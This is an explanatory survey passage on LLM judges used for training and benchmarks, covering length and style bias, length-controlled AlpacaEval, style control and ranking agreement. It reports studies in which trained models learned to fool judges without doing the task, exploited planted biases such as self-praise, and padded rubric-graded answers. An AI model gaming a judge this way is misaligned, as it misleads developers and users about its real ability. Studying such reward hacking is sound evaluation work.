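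The amount of reasoning the judge wrote also mattered. The 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens before each score. Training with versions that wrote about 200 or 40 tokens produced weaker models on average, and the shortest reasoning led to the worst over-optimisation.

### High scores for answers that didn't do the task

Reasoning judges had not solved the problem, despite the high scores. The scores given by gpt-oss-120b had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training and then shot up, so Liu and colleagues read the answers to find out why. In the 100 examples they inspected from a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the model consistently failed to do what the user had asked. It had found a kind of answer that misled gpt-oss-120b into giving a high score. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to catch these answers, but it still rated them highly.

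A likely explanation is that the small judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a model that learned to mislead them could also mislead gpt-oss-120b. The judges that hadn't copied the reasoning had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so it gave low scores to the models that exploited them. A rising score from the standard model may therefore mean only that it is also making mistakes.

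The answers also worked on a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama model on the second version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers instead of scoring one. Its reference model is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and OpenAI's o3-mini for hard prompts. They also trained a Llama model against a judge that compares answers, which took about six times as long. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style:

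| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model therefore won about 90% of creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash without doing the writing. The version trained against a judge that compares responses nearly matched o3 on both sets of prompts. In creative writing, both versions scored above GPT-4.1, which was the judge. Correcting for style didn't remove the advantage.

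The result may not generalise to every model and judge. Models based on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B didn't reach the same scores on Arena-Hard. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses that another company's judge lacks. A developer would notice the problem by reading a handful of answers, though it wouldn't be visible from the leaderboard alone.

A program can get a high win rate without any training. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found in 2024 that one that gave every prompt the same answer had a win rate of 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

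### Win rates and general abilities

Most over-optimised models don't fail so completely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for more ordinary damage in online preference training. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better answer in selected pairs, and DPO updates the model before it writes the next batch. The judge therefore sees new kinds of answers as the model changes.

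The researchers' main question was whether choosing the pairs carefully worked better than choosing them at random, and for win rates it mostly didn't. They also checked each model's accuracy on seven standard tests, which cover areas such as common sense and school science. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B, trained to avoid harmful answers with randomly chosen pairs. The win rate is against the model's own starting version:

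| Judge | Win rate | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small reward model | 97.9% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | +0.5 |
| Skywork, an 8B reward model | 60.9% | +1.2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 60.2% | 0.0 |

The model with the highest win rate, 97.9%, was also the only one that clearly lost ability. The win rates aren't directly comparable because each judge has its own standards, but a developer who saw only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

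Two other small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2B, lost even more when trained with DeBERTa, about 12 points on average. Each average covers three runs, and some runs lost almost nothing while others collapsed. Win rates also varied widely between runs, so a collapse may sometimes have lowered the win rate too. One Gemma model trained with Beaver, however, wrote shorter and shorter answers until, by step 500, it returned nothing for the 16 prompts the researchers checked, yet its win rate was above 70%.

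With judges from the GPT-5 family and randomly chosen pairs, average test accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.5 points, so models can learn from a strong judge without losing general ability. DeBERTa was also harmless when the goal was helpfulness, and accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Skywork did no harm in the table above, but average accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points for three models trained with it on general instructions. Their win rates were only 43 to 53%, which was some warning of the loss.

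### One planted bias

It is hard to tell from these experiments which of a judge's preferences caused the damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added a bias to the scores. They trained Qwen3 4B on the scores of a larger Qwen judge, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the trained models should come mainly from the bonus.

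They then tested the models on IFBench, which uses code to check whether an answer follows instructions, and on Arena-Hard:

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that learned to praise itself had the highest Arena-Hard score but was the worst at following instructions. The model trained without a bonus followed instructions best, yet its Arena-Hard score was lower than before training. The Arena-Hard differences are small and partly noise, but a reader could not tell from the scores that one model had lost 8 points on IFBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the learned habits happened to match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

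In a second set of runs on health questions, training with the judge without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. The Arena-Hard score also fell this time, from 10.3 to 8.5.

The models learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following data, they began exploiting the bonus for particular words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the model never exploited the bonus. Models tended to exploit a bias early if the feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers. Training for quality makes such a feature more frequent, and the bonus reinforces it further. Length and clear formatting are probably features of this kind, so a model would easily learn to exploit a judge's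 bias towards them.

### Accurate judges with incomplete criteria

A rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, should leave a judge less room for its own preferences. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI with medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. During training, one judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria separately but had no influence on training.

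With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited at each checkpoint in the medical runs, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that covered the right topic without making the required point. On HealthBench, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward kept rising and so gave no indication that training should stop.

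With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 21% of the newly credited medical criteria, and this share didn't grow. The model's HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. By these measures, a stronger judge solved most of the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained model with the original, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

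The rubrics are the likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good medical answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the panel's judgments without a rubric may have their own biases. But the same panel members judged both comparisons, so a more capable judge wouldn't by itself have removed the disagreement.

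### Predicting which errors a model will exploit

A judge can make many kinds of mistake that a model never learns to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, gave a way to predict before training which mistake a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they combined the two rates:

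exposure = N × p × f

The exposure of a given kind of worthless answer is N × p × f, the number of undeserved rewards to expect per training step. N is the number of answers the model writes in each step, p is the share of the starting model's answers that are of that kind, and f is how often the judge accepts that kind as correct. With N = 256, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1. A kind that makes up 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only 2.3, so the model should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

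Lyu and colleagues measured both rates for 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems and then trained a model against seven judges. In 12 of their 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. These are the predictions for those 12:

| Basis of the prediction | Runs in which it named the first exploited error |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| The judge's error rate alone | 6 |
| The model's habits alone | 2 |

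The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly in three of the four runs in which they had blocked one kind of answer, and in all six runs in which the model had learned only two kinds beforehand.

A judge's overall accuracy was much less useful. Two related judges were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on the model's ordinary answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. In the main runs, the model exploited judges only on hard problems, perhaps because most honest attempts fail there, so an undeserved reward stands out more from the rest of the group.

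The method has so far worked for one model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems with whole-number answers. That model almost never produced the 14 kinds of answer on its own (19 times in nearly 175,000 attempts), so the researchers had to teach it to produce them before training began. They also knew which kinds of answer to look for, and a developer can't calculate the exposure of an error that nobody has thought of.

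### When judge feedback improves a model

Training against an LLM judge can also improve a model on measures not used in training. Some of the evidence for this comes from other LLM judges. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports training on a rubric that drew on experts' knowledge. Two judges from different model families then scored the answers against a reference answer, without seeing the rubric, and also found an improvement. This check rules out gains that only the training judge would credit, but not mistakes that all the judges share.

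The same check can also cast doubt on a gain. In a small test reported in *Autorubric* (2026), the number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 with the judge used in training, but only from 25 to 26 with another judge. The second judge scored a new set of answers, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Code gives a more independent measure, at least for instructions that a program can check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scores an answer on each question, with help from small programs where a question has an exact answer, such as whether a text contains three commas. The researchers used the scores to train Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on IFEval, which checks instructions with code:

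| Feedback used in training | IFEval average |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| Checklists | 78.6 |
| The same judge without checklists | 75.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 |

The checklist model also gained about 3 points on Arena-Hard, so its scores from the judge and the code-based test both rose. The model trained with the same judge but no checklist got worse at following instructions. The Skywork model got worse too, yet it beat the checklist model on AlpacaEval by a wide margin. The checklist model's 1.3-point gain on IFEval is small and could be partly chance, and the programs used in its training check the same sort of instruction as IFEval. But it also improved on two other instruction-following tests.

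*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found a larger difference between the two kinds of feedback. A model trained on rubric grades scored 35.9% on HealthBench, while one trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9%. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which physicians wrote, so it may reward some of the same thoroughness that Mahmoud and colleagues found came at the expense of accuracy.

The best evidence comes from people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Another language model extracted a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of a set of published papers. The Qwen model saw only the goal and wrote a plan, which a frozen copy of the same model graded against the criteria. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the researchers strictly limited the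 length of the plan but not of the model's reasoning.

Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the new plans for 70% of the research goals, where chance would give 50%, and judged them sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84% of the automatically extracted criteria. The judge was no more capable than the model it trained, but it had information from the finished paper that the model lacked, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. Nobody carried out the plans to test whether the research would work.

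## How far did correcting for length repair AlpacaEval?

AlpacaEval's developers, who built it to help develop their own model, Alpaca, knew early on that the benchmark's judge preferred longer answers. They left this preference uncorrected because people shared it. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and crowdworkers 64% of the time. The crowdworkers often seemed to put style above facts, so the developers suspected that their own way of collecting ratings had caused some of the human preference.

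AlpacaEval's developers also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, close to the 65.7% for a single person. But when they used the rule to rank nine models, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's ranking. Nine models are too few for a precise figure, but the gap suggests that length helps predict which answer a person will prefer and is much less useful for predicting which model is better.

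This weakness mattered more once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues write that models could then exploit the judge's preference for length more than they probably could have exploited people's.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues couldn't observe how a model would do at equal length, so they estimated it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The formula adds up three terms and converts the sum into a probability:

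probability of a win = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives 50% when x is zero.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on the tested model. The function tanh limits the effect of very long answers. It is 0.76 when d is 1, 0.96 when d is 2, and never more than 1.

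Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. Without the instruction term, the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, which gives a predicted win rate of 69%. To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, which leaves a sum of 0.2 and a win rate of 55%. If the model's answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the reference answer, the raw prediction would have been 40%, and the corrected win rate would still be 55%.

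The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions. As with the raw win rate, a model compared with itself scores 50%. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fitted the other terms separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

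### Did the correction stop verbosity from paying?

For GPT-4 Turbo, the 41-point swing in win rate between prompts for concise and for detailed answers shrank to about 10 points. The correction did less for some other models in the same test:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
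| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

Correcting for length almost eliminated Mixtral's swing, but it reduced Claude 2.1's only from 15 points to 12 and slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Dubois and colleagues report a clearer improvement, with the spread falling from 25% to 10%, because they measured it relative to the size of the scores. Most of these models wrote shorter answers than the reference model, so the correction raised their scores, which made a swing of the same size proportionally smaller.

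A developer could still raise Claude 2.1's length-corrected score five points above its standard 25.3% by asking the model for more detail, though some of that gain may have been deserved because the answers were more detailed.

The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for this improvement is good but not conclusive. Two simpler corrections raised the correlation less. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average difference in length gave 0.96, and averaging the win rate on instructions where the model's answer was longer with the win rate where it was shorter gave 0.95.

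The second of these was also easy to game. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was then only 3.7%, but the averaging method gave the same answers a score 40.8 points higher. The regression at first gave them 25.9%, because it attributed the losses to the answers' short length. After Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, it gave them 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

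### Which models lost places

The correction rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024. These are some of the largest changes that Dubois and colleagues list for the top 15 and bottom five models:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
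| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

The Snorkel model was almost six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the correction and ten points behind after it. PairRM, which appears in three of the names, is a small model that ranks answers. Dubois and colleagues write that the biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences, while companies' closed models, which often write shorter answers, mostly gained.

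The paper calls this pattern "consistent with the hypothesis" that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the correction lowers the score of any model that wins by writing more, whatever the reason for its long answers. A team might have trained on the preferences of people or judges who like long answers without thinking about AlpacaEval. Rank changes are also a rough measure. Guanaco lost the most places in the table, but its score fell by only half a point, because nearby scores were close together.

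*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how much preference training gains from length. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers in five length ranges, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. The judge then compared each answer with a reference answer in the same range, so no correction was needed afterwards.

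They used these references to test Tulu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO training, which made the answers 39 to 45% longer. Training raised the 7B model's win rate by 4.7 points against the usual references and by 3.2 points against references of similar length. For the 70B model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Length therefore seems to have inflated the gains noticeably, but most of the improvement remained after controlling for it.

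### Comparing the corrected scores with people's choices

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the usual references and with those of similar length. They gave the model three different prompts. One asked for brief answers, one for detailed answers, and one for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

| Prompt | People, usual references | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected for length | People, references of similar length |
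|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw win rates were within about five points of people's choices, while the corrected ones were up to 24 points away. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length correction is unreliable. But this comparison is partly unfair, because the correction estimates what people would choose if the lengths were equal, not what they choose when the lengths differ. The last column is therefore a better test.

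By that test, the correction moved all three scores in the right direction, but they still differed from people's win rates by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The last error is the most serious because people preferred the answers written with the third prompt to reference answers of similar length, while the corrected score put them slightly below the reference model's. When the judge compared answers with references of similar length, its win rates were within about a point of people's.

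Choosing references of similar length therefore worked better than adjusting the scores afterwards, at least for one model and three prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this method has its own problems. GPT-4 Turbo may write worse answers when it has to meet a word count, which would make the tested model look better than it is.

### Models that always write long answers

The regression can measure the effect of length only if a model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether they do. If a model's answers are always longer than the reference answers, there are no comparisons at equal length, so the corrected score is a guess.

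Under this formula, a model that is always verbose could keep much of its advantage. Suppose every answer is so much longer than the reference answer that tanh(d) is always close to 1, and the model wins 69% of the time. The model term and φ must then add up to about 0.8, but the data can't determine how to divide that total. The corrected win rate is 69% if the model term is 0.8 and φ is 0, but 50% if those values are swapped. The penalty that Dubois and colleagues added against truncated answers discourages large values of φ, so it should favour the higher score.

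D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their own results. They trained Llama 3 8B in 20 ways, combining four datasets with five training methods. One version's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, its best gain was only 2.5 points, compared with 7.7 for the best version. The two were much closer on a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, at 5.1 and 6.0 points, which makes the evidence less clear. Extreme length didn't always raise the length-controlled win rate, which fell by 22 points for another version whose answers grew by over 12,000 characters.

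*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested the corrected score more directly, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. At the best length, this small model scored about as high as Mistral Medium, a much stronger competitor on the leaderboard.

The paper argues that the underlying problem is that many requests have no single right length. Someone asking about the tennis player Coco Gauff could want a few sentences to read on a phone or several pages for a report. The researchers therefore added a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction, and any answer over the limit lost automatically. This changed the ranking considerably. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a length-controlled win rate of 55.0%, compared with 34.4% for Llama 3 70B. With word limits, GPT-4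 Turbo won 29.2% of the time and Llama won 38.5%, largely because GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of instructions and Llama on only 10%. Although word limits make length part of the task, they also make the score depend heavily on whether a model can count words.

### Adding headings, lists and bold type

Length isn't the only feature that a regression can remove. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" for the human votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

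(A − B) / (A + B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It then puts the style features on a common scale and fits a coefficient for each, alongside the models' strengths. The resulting strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

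Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. At that coefficient, if two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the common scale wins about 56% of votes. After the correction, the small model Grok-2 mini fell from sixth place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

Li and colleagues applied a similar correction to the LLM judge on Arena-Hard, and tested it by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style:

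| Instruction | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| A chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking a model for more detail raised its raw score by nine points but lowered its corrected score by two. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise style-controlled scores by changing length or formatting, and none of the instructions in this table did so. But the correction may go too far. Asking for extra formatting barely changed the raw score but lowered the corrected score by almost seven points. Perhaps the instruction made the answers worse in other ways. If not, the formula penalises a model for using headings even when they have almost no effect on its raw score.

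Across 20 models, the corrected Arena-Hard ranking had a Spearman correlation of 98.6% with a style-controlled human ranking on hard prompts, up from 94.9% without the correction. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 88.1% with the same human ranking. Part of that gap probably comes from the prompts, since Arena-Hard's come from Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval's are simpler. All 20 models were released before LMSYS introduced style control, so the result doesn't show how well the correction would work once developers train with it in mind.

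### Features outside the formula

A regression can't fully separate style from quality if the two tend to occur together. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then count some of the benefit of good reasoning as an effect of length and remove it. If half of the length effect in the earlier example with a φ of 0.8 came from useful content, the fair win rate would be 62%, but the correction would still give 55%.

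Hu and colleagues found evidence that the judge rewards useful content, not length alone. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%.

The opposite error happens when a feature that sways the judge isn't in the formula. A correlated feature that is in the formula can pick up some of the missing feature's effect. When LMSYS corrected for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Without such a correlation, the missing feature's effect stays in the model's score. For example, if a confident tone adds 0.4 to the sum inside the logistic function, an otherwise evenly matched model that adopts this tone will win 60% of the time, even with the length term set to zero.

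AlpacaEval corrects only for length, but Soumik found that most of the newer judges he tested had a stronger preference for formatting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. The program that gave every prompt the same answer succeeded on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, so its success didn't depend on length.

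Dubois and colleagues note that adding more terms to their method would let it handle other biases. They considered self-preference but left it out, partly because GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, as judges, ranked five models in the same order. But the gaps between the models changed a lot depending on the judge. Mistral Large led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and by 11.2 points when Mistral Large was.

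Other leaderboards have kept adding features to the correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on human votes that corrects for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. A program can easily measure all three, but counting how often an answer flatters the user or sounds more certain than it should is much harder. Someone also has to suspect that such a feature matters before adding it to the formula.

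## Do win rates still track real differences between models?

A biased judge can still put models in the right order. If one model is much better than another, the judge's preference for headings may change the margin without changing the winner. To learn how often judges get the order right, researchers compare the judges' rankings with rankings that don't depend on an LLM's opinion. These are based on accuracy on questions with known answers or on human votes, although voters make mistakes too.

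### Rankings compared with accuracy

The best evidence for judges comes from questions with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five existing benchmarks and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. A judge compared these answers in pairs, without seeing the correct one, and picked the answer it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt converted the judge's picks into Bradley-Terry ratings and checked whether they ranked the models in the same order as accuracy did.

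These are the Kendall correlations for four of the judges they tested. The first two are OpenAI models, phi-4 comes from Microsoft and Gemma 3 from Google:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
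| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, Spearman's correlation was above 0.9 on every benchmark except SimpleQA, and only 6 to 9% of model pairs came out in the wrong order.

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than any of the models it ranked. When it compared the models' answers with each other, it still put only about 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order. When it marked each answer right or wrong separately, that rose to 38%. A judge can therefore sometimes rank models by how well they answer questions it can't answer itself. But phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B answered about as few questions correctly, and their comparisons put around 40% of the pairs in the wrong order, not much better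 than chance.

Remeli and Hardt then corrected the ratings for length, headings, lists, bold type and the judge's preference for its own model family, but the correlations barely changed. In 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Even when they used only those comparisons, Kendall's correlation with accuracy was 0.68.

One reason is that some flaws a judge notices are more common in weaker models. Some models don't stop after their final answer, but repeat it or invent new questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o never did this, while the tiny Qwen3 0.6B did it in 98% of its answers. To test whether repetition sways the judge, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither answer had the flaw and added three extra copies of the question and answer to the end of one of them. The judge, o3, had preferred the first answer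 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the first answer had the repetition and rose to 81% when the second one did.

When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the repetition had no clear effect, but with only 108 such pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The judge seems to choose by correctness when it can, and otherwise by tidiness. Tidiness is a useful clue to which model is stronger as long as weak models are untidy. A developer who trained a weak model to stop after its final answer would raise its rating and make its answers more pleasant to read, without making them more accurate.

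Three features of the experiment made the judge's task easier than it is on a leaderboard. The judge had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, while on AlpacaEval it has to pick the one people would prefer. The models differed greatly in ability. The researchers also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although restoring them on GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41, lowered the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

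### What judges can tell from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives separate evidence that judges detect real ability. The researchers took questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They had the judge compare pairs of solutions, all of them correct, including the models' reasoning and tool use. They then used these comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions.

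Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Predictions from measurable features such as length and prose style weren't reliably better than this baseline, so the judge's choices probably depended on more than style.

The method was less dependable over a longer period. In maths and science, it did no better than the guess in four of the ten half-years tested. When calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, whose solutions looked different from anything in the calibration data. The judge also relied on the models' reasoning, which leaderboard judges often don't get. Hiding that reasoning made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

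### Arena-Hard and benchmarks with known answers

Feuer and colleagues found a much weaker link with accuracy when they compared a real leaderboard with separate tests. They calculated how closely eight top models' scores matched across four benchmarks. Two of these, Stanford's HELM and the regularly updated LiveBench, use questions with known answers.

| Benchmarks compared | Pearson correlation |
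|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two tests with known answers agree with each other, and the LLM judge agrees fairly well with human voters. Agreement between the tests and either the judge or the voters is weaker, and both tests agree less with the judge than with the voters.

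Eight models are too few for firm conclusions. With so few, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.9. The benchmarks also use different questions, so a low correlation may only mean that the model that writes the most helpful answers isn't the best at exams. Remeli and Hardt avoided this problem by measuring accuracy and the judge's preferences on the same questions.

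The choice of questions may affect an LLM judge's rankings less than one would expect. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered technical prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. Perhaps the models that answer technical questions well also answer other questions well, but Feuer and colleagues suspect that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject. This would be the case if the scores mostly reflected a style of answering that each model keeps across subjects.

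### When the lead is small

On AlpacaEval, Xu and colleagues found little agreement with voters on leads of under two points, the size that papers usually report. *The Progress Illusion* shows a similar drop on other benchmarks. These are the Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena's ranking:

| Benchmark | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
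| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

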